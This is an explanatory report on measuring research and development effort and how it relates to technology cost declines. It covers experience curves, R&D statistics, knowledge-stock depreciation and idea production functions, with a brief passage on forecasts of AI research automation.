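# Measuring R&amp;D effort and its relation to technology cost improvement

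## What research effort and cost improvement mean

Research and development (R&D) is one of the main reasons technologies become cheaper. Economists and engineers study this link to forecast what a solar panel, a battery or a computer chip will cost in ten or twenty years, and to help governments and companies decide how much to spend on research. They want to know how much faster a technology gets cheaper if research on it doubles. No single number answers this question, because technologies differ and people mean different things by "research" and by "doubling" it.

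### Effort and cost

The OECD defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", together with work on new applications of existing knowledge. Research effort is the resources spent on such work for a technology in a given period, such as engineers' salaries, laboratory equipment, test runs and computing time. It excludes the resources used to make or install the product. A solar company raises its research effort by hiring fifty chemists to find a better coating, but not by opening a second factory to build the same panel, even if its staff learn something there. Effort is an input, so it can be high even when the research finds nothing.

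Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology's output or capacity, such as a tonne of aluminium or a watt of solar capacity, with quality held fixed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used inflation-adjusted cost per unit because it let them compare 62 very different technologies. They conceded that the unit itself can change; a transistor on a modern chip, for example, performs quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades. Many data series also record prices rather than costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the two alike, so a fall in profit margins can be mistaken for technical progress.

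Costs need to be compared at fixed quality because much research aims to make a product better, not cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cite a study of Indian firms by Dosi and colleagues in which unit costs, uncorrected for quality, tended to rise with experience in the research-intensive industries. Costs probably rose because the research went into improving the goods. A reader who took the figures at face value would conclude that research makes products more expensive.

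### Growth rates and elasticities

A growth rate is a percentage change per year. According to Farmer and Lafond's figures, the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, which is a growth rate of −10%. Because the decline compounds, a steady rate like that halves the cost roughly every six and a half years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If cost has an elasticity of −0.15 to research, then 1% more research lowers cost by about 0.15%, and doubling research lowers it by about 10%, because 2 to the power −0.15 is 0.90. For small changes, the growth rate of cost is the elasticity times the growth rate of research. Most studies fit a line through historical data, which gives only the percentage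 change in one quantity that accompanies a 1% change in the other, whether or not one causes the other.

### Stocks and flows

"Doubling research" can mean doubling the amount spent in a year, which is a flow, or doubling the total of all past spending, which is a stock. The stock changes much more slowly.

Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on a technology for ten years, bringing the stock to $1,000 million. In year eleven it doubles the budget to $200 million and keeps it there. The flow rises by 100%, but the stock reaches $1,200 million that year instead of $1,100 million, and takes five years at the new rate to double from $1,000 million. Now let unit cost depend on the stock with the elasticity of −0.15 from above, ignoring delays and knowledge that goes out of date.

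| Year | Stock with spending at $100m | Fall in cost that year | Stock with spending at $200m | Fall in cost that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $1,100m | 1.4% | $1,200m | 2.7% |
| 15 | $1,500m | 1.0% | $2,000m | 1.6% |
| 20 | $2,000m | 0.8% | $3,000m | 1.0% |

In this invented case, doubling the budget nearly doubles the pace at first. By year twenty, the pace is only about a third faster than it would have been, and slower than the old budget's pace in year eleven. Flat spending produces smaller and smaller percentage cuts in cost. To keep costs falling by 1.4% a year, the stock must keep growing by 10% a year, which requires spending $110 million in year twelve, $121 million in year thirteen, and so on indefinitely. The exact figures depend on the equation, but Cunningham and colleagues read the evidence as showing the same pattern in ordinary industries from agriculture to semiconductors,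 where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

### Two laws with no research in them

The two best-known rules for forecasting technology costs leave research effort out altogether.

The older one comes from Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer. In 1936 he reported that each time the total number of aircraft produced doubled, the labour needed to build one more fell by 20%. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, write the rule, now called Wright's law, as

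C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^b

where x is cumulative production (a stock), C(x) is unit cost at that point, and C₀ and x₀ are the values at some earlier date. The exponent b is an elasticity, and it is negative when costs fall. The percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling is the learning rate, 1 − 2^b. Wright's 20% corresponds to a b of about −0.32. Since only doublings count, the step from 1,000 aircraft to 2,000 brings the same percentage saving as the step from 10 to 20.

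Learning rates vary a great deal, and some are negative. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them, although South Korea seems to have managed some local learning. Ouassou and colleagues found that even for frequently studied technologies, the uncertainty in a learning rate can often be as large as the rate itself.

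Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, about the number of transistors on a chip, which he expected to double every two years. In its general form it applies to any technology whose unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is time in years and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when a technology is improving. A μ of −0.105 means that cost falls by 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond applied this form to 53 technologies and found very different rates. The inflation-adjusted cost of coal has shown no long-term trend over 150 years. The cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled since the industry's early years. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

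Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, while Moore's law predicts it from time. Nagy and colleagues tested them by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and checking the forecast against what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The economist Devendra Sahal gave a simple explanation for this similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with μ = b × r. With Wright's own learning rate, for example, growth in cumulative production of about 39% a year yields a cost decline of 10% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) confirms that under constant growth no data on cost could separate the two laws, and in practice cumulative production does tend to follow a fairly smooth exponential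 path.

Nagy and colleagues use cumulative production as a proxy for effort, which is harder to measure. Atouife and Jenkins object that cumulative production reflects not only research but also larger factories, cheaper finance, better design and more practised installers. A curve based on production alone therefore attributes savings from research to production. Ouassou and colleagues call this "mainly a philosophical issue" as long as research budgets and production move together. If they stop moving together, the forecast can be wrong.

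### Why a forecaster wants effort in the equation

There is a reasonable case for leaving research effort out of cost forecasts. Nagy and colleagues also tested an equation by the economist William Nordhaus that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Technology datasets often have only fifteen or twenty yearly points, so an extra variable tends to fit noise. For a business-as-usual forecast at a given date, Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law as good as Wright's and more convenient. Farmer and Lafond think data on research or patents would probably improve on these simple methods, but they did not test this.

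The better argument for including effort is that a trend over time is safe to extend only while the effort behind it keeps growing as it did before. Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density about every two years, doesn't show how much that effort has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that maintaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, as the paper assumes, a team of the early-1970s size working on recent problems would need about 36 years to double chip density instead of two.

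The second reason concerns policy. A government that relies on a learning curve with production as the only cause of falling costs can use it only to justify building more. Jamasb (2007) makes this criticism in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves* about energy technologies, where the choice is often between funding research and funding deployment.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) illustrates how a stall affects a forecast in AI, where computing power is a large research input. It measures progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. In its model, if the computing power used for experiments and training grows half as fast, this length also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that agents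 will reach month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. This result depends on the assumption that computing power, rather than human or machine labour, limits research.

Those dates already look late. The trend behind them had a doubling time of seven months, but METR, the organisation that devised the measure, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Extrapolations can also give dates that are too late, and machines that multiply research effort are one way this can happen. When AI systems do part of the research on AI, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Effort then no longer depends only on how many people a company hires or how many chips it buys. Cunningham and colleagues show that whether progress keeps accelerating without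 more people or chips depends on the elasticities around that loop, which a trend line does not include.

More research effort does not necessarily bring proportionally more progress. Two factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams may duplicate each other's work, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably set off an explosion in technology, but he argues that the returns to a workforce that grew slowly are a poor guide to the returns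 to one that becomes enormous very quickly.

### What makes the effect hard to measure

Almost every attempt to measure how research effort affects costs faces three difficulties. Nobody observes research effort directly, so analysts use proxies such as spending, headcounts and patents, each of which misses part of it. Effort also tends to grow along with production and over time, which makes statistical estimates of what each contributed unstable. Finally, lower costs can themselves raise effort, because a cheaper product sells more and, as Atouife and Jenkins note of solar manufacturers, firms pay for research out of sales.

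Most published evidence does not directly link research effort to cost, which is the link a forecaster would most like to see. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, a review of more than 200 papers, found that two kinds of study dominate: those linking market demand or policy to patents, and those linking cumulative capacity to cost. The patent studies do not trace whether the patents led to cheaper products, and the capacity studies usually leave out research. Researchers have tried to fill this gap in several ways. Energy economists fit two-factor learning curves, which include both cumulative research and cumulative production. Others compare decades of research effort with decades of progress in chips, crops and medicine, or use natural experiments such as the Second World War, when military need drove American arms production more than prices did. Company accounts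 and engineers' breakdowns of a product's cost give more detail on fewer cases. For AI, the evidence includes spending records, trends in computing efficiency and a small number of direct experiments.

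## Statistical records: counting research effort in money, people and patents

Most figures for research effort come from questionnaires in which statistical offices ask companies, universities and laboratories what they spent on R&D in a year and how many people worked on it. Most offices take their definitions from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the seventh edition of a guide that grew out of a 1963 meeting in Frascati, Italy. The figures are good enough for rough comparisons between countries, but they are much worse at showing how much research went into one technology, such as solar panels, which is what a cost forecaster needs.

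### What counts as R&D

Under the manual's rules, an activity is R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, planned and budgeted, and able to give results that others could reproduce. Routine testing and copying do not qualify. A manufacturer that takes apart a rival's product to learn how to make it more cheaply has not done R&D, even if its engineers spend a year on the work and cut costs by a third.

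The OECD divides R&D into basic research, applied research and experimental development. In one of its examples, studying how a class of polymer reactions behaves is basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to produce polymers with particular properties is applied research, and scaling the process up from the laboratory is experimental development.

Most R&D spending goes to development. In the United States, development accounted for $625 billion in 2023, against $174 billion for applied research and $138 billion for basic research, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* from NCSES, the federal statistical agency for science and engineering. NCSES estimates that the total rose to $993 billion in 2024. China spends about as much. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites OECD figures for 2024 of $1.03 trillion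 for China and $1.01 trillion for the United States. These figures are converted at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate that adjusts for differences in general price levels. It does not adjust specifically for what engineers or laboratory equipment cost in each country, so a gap of 2% is too small to show which country does more research. The OECD (2026) will publish its first official spending figures for 2025 in March 2027.

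Companies sometimes change what they count as R&D. In the survey for 2023, some American firms removed spending that did not meet the definition. Total US R&D, adjusted for inflation, grew by only $10 billion that year, compared with $40 billion the year before and an estimated $26 billion the year after. NCSES warns that the new figures are not fully comparable with those from before 2023. A forecaster who missed this warning would overestimate the slowdown in research, because part of it came from the change in reporting.

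### Engineering on the factory floor

A lot of the work that makes products cheaper happens after R&D has officially ended. Building and testing a prototype counts as R&D, but most trial production does not. In one OECD example, a factory will assemble a new product by automatic welding, and engineers adjust the settings on the welding equipment until it runs as fast and efficiently as possible. This work lowers unit cost directly but is not counted as R&D. Most tooling up and trouble-shooting is also excluded, but if a fault on the production line leads to new research, the OECD counts that research as "feedback" R&D.

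Large energy projects are harder still to classify. For the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, only the extra cost of the plant's experimental features should count as R&D, but the organisations that pay for large projects often cannot separate that cost from the rest. Small engineering firms usually have no R&D department and tend to do their research under the heading of "design and drawing". In *R&D and Productivity Growth*, a review for the US Congressional Budget Office, Arnold (2005) considers formal business R&D "only a small fraction of true R&D". He does not give a figure for the fraction, which would be very hard to estimate.

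Unrecorded research effort tends to grow with production, because a factory that produces more has more production engineers and more faults to fix. A statistical model that includes only recorded R&D and cumulative production will therefore attribute the engineers' cost savings to production. The omission would have little effect on a forecast if unrecorded effort were a constant share of the total, because a 10% rise in recorded research would then mean a 10% rise in all research.

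Research and production also help each other. *Endogenizing R&D and Market Experience in the "Bottom-Up" Energy-Systems ERIS Model* (Barreto and Kypreos, 2004) cites a study of wind turbines in which research programmes seemed to succeed more often when they worked on problems that had come up in operation.

### Company accounts and missing technologies

Businesses account for 73% of R&D spending in OECD countries (OECD, 2026). In the United States, they carried out $722 billion of R&D in 2023 and paid for $635 billion of it themselves, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Most research effort therefore has to be measured from company records.

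Accounting rules affect when this spending appears. According to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024), a company's R&D expense excludes the purchase of long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment but includes their depreciation. If a company builds a $50 million test facility and depreciates it evenly over ten years, its R&D expense rises by $5 million in each of those years. A company that is expanding its laboratories quickly is therefore buying more research capacity than its R&D expense suggests. The same problem arises with the chips that AI developers buy for research.

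A worse problem for cost studies is that R&D statistics group spending by company and industry, not by technology. Even the industry can be wrong. Arnold notes that some American computer and drug manufacturers employed more people in sales and distribution than in production or research, so statisticians classed them as trading companies and counted all their research under trade. He reports that about three-quarters of the R&D recorded under wholesale trade probably belonged to computers and pharmaceuticals.

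Governments publish what they spend on solar or nuclear research, but companies often prefer not to disclose their spending. Miketa and Schrattenholzer (2004), in *Experiments with a Methodology to Model the Role of R&D Expenditures*, took public spending on solar and wind power from the International Energy Agency, but their figures for business spending are estimates from 44 companies. Barreto and Kypreos used similar estimates for six technologies, mostly covering OECD countries, and cautioned that the numbers were illustrative. This table shows their figures for 1997, in millions of 1998 dollars, with each technology's share of the total.

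| Technology | Government R&D | Business R&D | Share of government R&D | Share of all R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear | 749 | 24 | 55% | 23% |
| Solar panels | 211 | 198 | 15% | 12% |
| Wind turbines | 143 | 266 | 10% | 12% |
| Advanced coal | 116 | 104 | 8% | 7% |
| Gas fuel cells | 86 | 294 | 6% | 11% |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | 69 | 1,062 | 5% | 34% |

An analyst with only the public figures would conclude that nuclear power received more than half of the research and gas turbines almost none, but gas turbines come first once company spending is included. Public budgets can also change independently of company spending. The OECD reports that government budgets for energy and environmental research fell by 8.0% after several years of strong growth, but we can't infer from this what research turbine or battery makers did themselves.

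### Which research belongs to a technology

Even perfect company records would leave open which research to count. Solar cells are semiconductor devices, so their makers could use purified silicon, crystal-growing methods and a great deal of processing knowledge that the electronics industry had already paid for. Economists call such benefits spillovers, meaning gains from research that go to someone other than the organisation that did it.

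A narrow count of solar research leaves out this help. The table above shows that governments and companies together spent $409 million on solar research in 1997. If solar panels then became cheaper because of a method from a chip factory, someone using a narrow count would credit the saving to solar researchers.

A broad count includes too much. By Arnold's figures, American manufacturers of computers and electronics spent about $41 billion of private money on R&D in 2001, roughly a hundred times the solar total, and most of that research had nothing to do with solar cells. If solar companies and governments had doubled their own research, a narrow count would have risen by 100% and a broad one by about 1%. The same fall in cost would then imply very different effects of research, depending on the count used. An analyst can compromise by including a share of semiconductor research, say a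 tenth, but the result will then depend heavily on the share assumed.

Barreto and Kypreos add up research from the whole world and assume that every region benefits from all of it. This assumption is convenient but probably overstates the benefit, because a region needs its own engineers to use foreign research.

Some apparent spillovers are errors in price statistics. Arnold points out that if statisticians adjust the price of personal computers for better quality but do not adjust the price of the microprocessors inside them, computer makers will appear to have become more productive, as if they had benefited from knowledge from the chip industry. The improvement actually came from better chips, which chip makers developed through research and sold to the computer makers.

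### Turning money into a quantity of research

US spending on R&D rose by 79% between 2017 and 2024, from $554 billion to an estimated $993 billion, according to NCSES. In 2017 dollars it rose by 43%, to $792 billion, so inflation accounted for nearly half of the increase.

To make this adjustment, statisticians divide spending by a deflator, usually a general price index. Such an index covers everything an economy produces, whereas much research money goes on the salaries of highly trained people. Suppose general prices rise by 2% a year and research salaries by 3%. If a laboratory's budget rises at the same rate as general prices, its effort will look constant in inflation-adjusted dollars, but after thirty years its salary budget will pay for a quarter fewer researchers. If its product is improving more slowly by then, an analyst might conclude that research has become less productive,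 when part of the explanation is that fewer people are doing it.

Bloom and colleagues avoid this by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. They call the result the number of effective researchers, which is how many people the budget could hire if all of it went on salaries. At a wage of $100,000, a laboratory with a budget of $10 million has 100 effective researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment and employs only 50 people. Bloom and colleagues used this unit to measure the growing research effort behind Moore's law.

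The method works well as long as wages roughly track the prices of everything else the laboratory buys. If the price of its equipment halves, the laboratory can run many more experiments for the same $10 million, but its measured effort is still 100 effective researchers. A better deflator would combine salaries with the prices of instruments and materials, weighted by their shares of the budget. Such an index is harder to build, especially for research that relies on computing power, as at AI companies, because the price of computing has changed so much.

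### Counting people

Counting researchers rather than spending avoids the need for a deflator. The OECD recommends counting both headcount, which is the number of people who do some research, and full-time equivalents, which are the hours people spent on R&D divided by the hours in a normal working year. An engineer who gives 40% of her time to research adds one to the headcount and 0.4 to the full-time equivalents. Full-time equivalents are the better measure of research effort because many university staff also teach and many company engineers also support production.

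Nobody can count as more than one full-time equivalent, so a researcher who works seventy hours a week counts the same as a colleague who works forty. People who spend less than about twenty working days a year on research generally drop out of both counts, including an engineer who improves a factory process one day a month. An accountant who works only for a research team counts as R&D staff, but one who does the same bookkeeping in a central accounts department does not, so a company can change its reported R&D staff by moving an accountant between departments.

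A count of people also gives everyone equal weight. The OECD separates researchers from technicians and support staff, but an exceptional chemist counts the same as a mediocre one, and doctoral students usually count as researchers. Measuring effective researchers, by dividing spending by a standard wage, partly corrects for this. If a company pays twice the standard wage for a better engineer, that engineer counts as two effective researchers. This is accurate if the engineer is twice as productive, but it overstates research effort if rivals have merely bid up the pay of scarce specialists. Neither method accounts for research done by software, because the OECD's manual treats human input as inherent to creative work and requires a researcher on every project.

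### Patents and papers

Patent records are easier to use than spending records because patent offices publish them with dates and sort them by technology. An analyst can count solar patents for any year without asking companies for data. Studies therefore often use patents as a proxy for research effort, although a patent is a result of research rather than an input to it.

The difference matters because a patent count reflects both how much research people did and how well it went. If the number of researchers on a technology rises from 1,000 to 2,000 while annual patents per hundred researchers fall from ten to five, the count stays at 100 a year and effort appears constant. Conversely, in a year with an unexpected breakthrough, patents rise and costs may soon fall even though research effort has not increased. A study that uses patents to measure effort will then exaggerate what extra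 effort can do. Some models avoid this problem by treating patents as a result of research spending and market growth.

Companies also keep many results secret. If rivals can see and copy a new feature, a firm has to patent it or risk losing exclusive use of it, but the firm can often hide a better way of running a furnace. Patent counts are therefore likely to miss many of the process improvements that reduce unit cost.

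Scientific papers have a similar weakness, though some evidence suggests that their number follows the number of scientists fairly closely. A review by the economist Matt Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was very stable during the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. Bloom and colleagues measure medical research effort by counting scientific articles or clinical trials. Trials are closer to a true input, since running one is itself research and the OECD treats the first three phases of drug trials as R&D. But a plain count gives a trial with 50 patients the same weight as one with 20,000.

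### Adding up the years

Cost equations often need a knowledge stock instead of one year's effort. Analysts usually calculate it with the perpetual-inventory formula, which they borrowed from the measurement of machinery and buildings:

K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t−1) + R(t−lag)

K(t) is the knowledge stock at the end of year t, and d is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that goes out of date each year. R is annual research spending, and the lag is the number of years before research affects costs. Both d and the lag are hard to observe.

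A hypothetical technology has a knowledge stock of $1,000 million and research spending of $100 million a year. In year 1, spending doubles to $200 million and stays there. With a lag of two years, the extra money first enters the stock in year 3.

| Year | Research entering the stock | Stock if d = 3% | Stock if d = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| 1 | $100m | $1,070m | $950m |
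| 2 | $100m | $1,138m | $908m |
| 3 | $200m | $1,304m | $971m |
| 4 | $200m | $1,465m | $1,026m |
| 5 | $200m | $1,621m | $1,072m |

With identical spending, the stock grows by 62% over five years at the low depreciation rate and by 7% at the high one. If unit cost has an elasticity of −0.15 with respect to the stock, unit cost falls by 7% in the first case and by 1% in the second.

The assumption has just as much influence when an analyst works backwards from a known fall in cost. Suppose cost fell by 7% and research was the only cause. With d at 3%, the elasticity is −0.15, and the learning-by-research rate is 10% for each doubling of the stock. With d at 15%, the same 7% has to come from a much smaller increase in knowledge, so the elasticity becomes −1.04 and the learning-by-research rate 52%.

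The starting stock also matters. If spending had been $100 million a year for a very long time, the stock would have settled at the level where new research just replaces what goes out of date, which is $3,333 million with d at 3% and $667 million with d at 15%. From these starting points, the doubled budget raises the stock by 9% with d at 3% and by 39% with d at 15%, so the higher depreciation rate now gives faster growth.

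Energy modelers have chosen depreciation rates and lags mostly by precedent. Miketa and Schrattenholzer took a depreciation rate of 3% from one earlier author and a lag of two years from another, and applied both to solar and wind. Barreto and Kypreos assumed no lag and tried depreciation rates from 0 to 15%, because estimates for energy technologies did not yet exist. Neither model depreciates production experience as it does research knowledge, an asymmetry that Miketa and Schrattenholzer say they kept to stay consistent with earlier work.

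Depreciation rates as high as 15% come from studies of what R&D earns for firms. Arnold, who reports them, finds them surprising because knowledge does not wear out as machines do. His explanation is that a firm's profit from an invention shrinks as rivals copy it or produce something better. That is a good reason to write off the value of research to the firm, but a poor one to write off the same research in a cost equation. When rivals copy a cheaper process, the inventor loses profit, but the product stays cheap and may get cheaper. A low rate therefore seems more plausible for a whole technology, except where new designs make old knowledge useless or experienced teams break up.

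The choice of depreciation rate can change policy advice. Barreto and Kypreos used a model to divide a research budget among the six energy technologies. In the model, costs rise again when knowledge goes out of date and is not replaced, an effect they call "forgetting-by-not-doing". At higher depreciation rates, more of the budget was spent overall. A larger share went to gas turbines, which were already competitive, and smaller shares went to solar panels and fuel cells. However, they kept the learning rates fixed, and they acknowledge that these should be re-estimated from the data for each new depreciation rate.

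## Theory: equations that link research effort to cost

A forecaster needs an equation to turn a knowledge stock into a cost. Bloom and colleagues use one from the theory of economic growth, where it describes the technology of a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips and crops. A forecast of what extra research will do depends on the equation's two exponents, one for how much researchers get in each other's way and one for how quickly improvements become harder to find.

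### The idea production function

In the early 1990s, Paul Romer and other economists built models in which the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. If a country doubled its researchers, its technology would grow twice as fast for ever. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrial economies contradicted this. In the United States, by Bloom and colleagues' measure, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been stable or has even declined. Jones changed Romer's model so that the same effort could bring less growth as technology advanced. Applied to a single technology, his idea production function is

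dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the technology's efficiency, or output per dollar, so unit cost is 1/A. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the amount by which efficiency rises in a year. R is research effort in that year, and δ is a constant that depends on the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new improvements to research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many improvements. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) suggests that λ may be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of improvement takes four times as many researchers. Economists have not agreed on a value. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding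 researchers. But Bloom and colleagues mention that λ could even exceed 1 if researchers benefit from being part of a larger network.

The exponent β measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder. Each 1% rise in efficiency lowers the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve by about β%. For example, if β is 0.5 and efficiency has quadrupled, the same team adds twice as much efficiency per year as it used to, but to a base four times as large, so the growth rate is half what it was. Two opposite effects determine β. Past discoveries help today's researchers, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". But researchers may also find the most obvious ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find, just as each fish caught from a pond of 100 makes the next harder to catch.

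Particular values of the exponents turn the equation into other well-known models.

| λ | β | Resulting model | Effect of permanently doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Moore's law | None |
| 1 | 0 | Romer's model | Growth rate doubles for good |
| 1 | Above 0 | Learning-by-research curve | Growth doubles at first, then returns to its old path |
| Between 0 and 1 | Above 0 | Jones's model with duplication | Growth less than doubles at first, then returns to its old path |

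Erdil and colleagues consider the equation suitable only if A is a measure that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. The inverse of unit cost usually qualifies, but the percentage of sunlight that a solar panel converts into electricity does not, because it cannot exceed 100%.

### Growth on a steady path

A technology is on a steady path, which economists call a balanced growth path, when effort and efficiency both grow at constant percentage rates. Let g_R be the growth rate of effort. Since g_A is constant on this path, δ × R^λ × A^(−β) must be constant as well. R^λ grows at the rate λ × g_R while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, so the two must cancel out:

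λ × g_R = β × g_A

Rearranging gives the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If r is 2, each doubling of effort goes with two halvings of cost.

Technologies tend to return to this path after a disturbance. Cunningham and colleagues show that the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, changes at the rate λ × g_R − β × g_A. If efficiency is growing faster than r times the growth rate of effort, this expression is negative and progress slows. If efficiency is growing more slowly than that, progress speeds up.

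An analyst can therefore estimate r by dividing one growth rate by another. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It cannot separate λ from β, because a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 gives the same r as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25. To separate them, an analyst needs at least four measurements of efficiency and a period in which effort grew unevenly. Even these data may not be enough. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort makes the equation fit significantly better than it does with λ set to zero, which would mean that effort has no effect. Research may still have had an effect in these cases, because an analyst cannot distinguish it from a trend over time using short, noisy records.

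On the steady path, a rapid fall in research productivity can also be misleading. If growth is constant while effort rises by 7% a year, growth per unit of effort must fall by about 7% a year, whatever the value of β. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines for semiconductors and for one of their measures of corn research, even though their estimates of β, with λ set to 1, are 0.2 for semiconductors and 4.5 for corn. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly mainly because the industry expanded its research so much.

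### From yearly effort to a learning-by-research curve

The idea production function uses the effort of a single year, whereas the learning curves of energy economists use a stock of past research. Integration connects them. Moving A to the left-hand side gives

A^(β−1) dA = δ × R^λ dt

Adding up both sides from year 0 to year t gives

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = β × δ × (the sum of R^λ over those years)

If λ is 1, the sum is all the research done since year 0. The efficiency that the technology already had in year 0 can count as the result of earlier research, a starting stock equal to A(0)^β / (βδ). Let Z be the starting stock plus all research since. Then A^β = βδZ, and unit cost is

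C = 1/A = (βδZ)^(−1/β)

This is Wright's law with cumulative research in place of cumulative production. Each doubling of Z lowers cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/β), which is the learning-by-research rate. When λ is 1, r equals 1/β, so the elasticity of cost to cumulative research is −r. An energy modeler's learning-by-research rate of 10% is then equivalent to a growth economist's r of about 0.15.

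The two equations differ if λ is below 1, because the way a budget is spread over time then matters. With a λ of 0.5, $400 million spent in one year adds as much knowledge as $100 million in each of two years, even though it costs twice as much. A plain sum of past spending would count the single year as adding twice as much.

They also give different results if knowledge goes out of date. The idea production function has no depreciation and no lag, so constant effort lowers cost forever. With depreciation, the knowledge stock levels off under constant effort, and cost then stops falling.

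### What happens when effort stops growing

In an invented example, a technology's cost halves every two years while research effort doubles every four years. Efficiency therefore grows twice as fast as effort, so r is 2. If λ is 1, β must be 0.5.

Now suppose the firms hold their effort at its present level. Because effort has been doubling every four years, the research stock equals about 5.8 years of effort at that level. The stock also doubled every four years while effort was growing, but at constant effort its next doubling takes 5.8 years and the one after that takes 11.5. Each doubling still cuts cost by three-quarters, because the exponent 1/β is 2.

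The table compares this with a technology that has the same history and r, but a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. Cost starts at 100.

| Years after the freeze | Effort keeps growing | Effort frozen, λ = 1, β = 0.5 | Effort frozen, λ = 0.5, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 13 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

A freeze in effort barely affects cost in the first two years, but after ten years the first technology costs more than four times what it would have with growing effort. By then its cost is falling 12% a year, down from 29%. The second technology's cost decline slows less because improvements to it become harder to find more gradually. An analyst could not have told which technology was which from any record before the freeze, since only r can be inferred from a steady path.

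Bloom and colleagues call this dependence on growing effort a "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place. They think slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth.

### A search model of design

The idea production function does not explain why β is large for some technologies and small for others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation based on how the parts of a product affect one another.

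The theory starts from a 1986 model by John Muth, in which engineers improve a single component by trial and error. Each attempt produces a new version with a random cost between 0 and 1, and the engineers keep it only if it is cheaper than the current one. When the cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success lowers the cost to 0.05 on average. At that cost, only one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

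Real components interact. A lighter brake disc may need a different calliper, for example, and a cheaper disc is no help if the new calliper costs more than the disc saves. McNerney and colleagues therefore assume that changing one component also changes the cost of others. In the simplest version each component affects d components, including itself. An attempt then goes as follows:

1. The engineers pick a component at random.
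2. They identify all d components that depend on it.
3. Each of these components gets a new random cost.
4. The engineers keep the change only if the d components together cost less than before.

A success now requires a good combination of d random costs, which is much rarer than one good draw. If d is 3 and the components' costs have halved, the next success is about eight times less likely. McNerney and colleagues show that after many attempts cost follows a power law:

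C ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

The parameter γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component. It is 1 if all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. In that case, connectivity has the following effect.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Increase in total attempts needed to halve cost | Fall in cost with each doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
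| 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 4 | 16 times | 16% |

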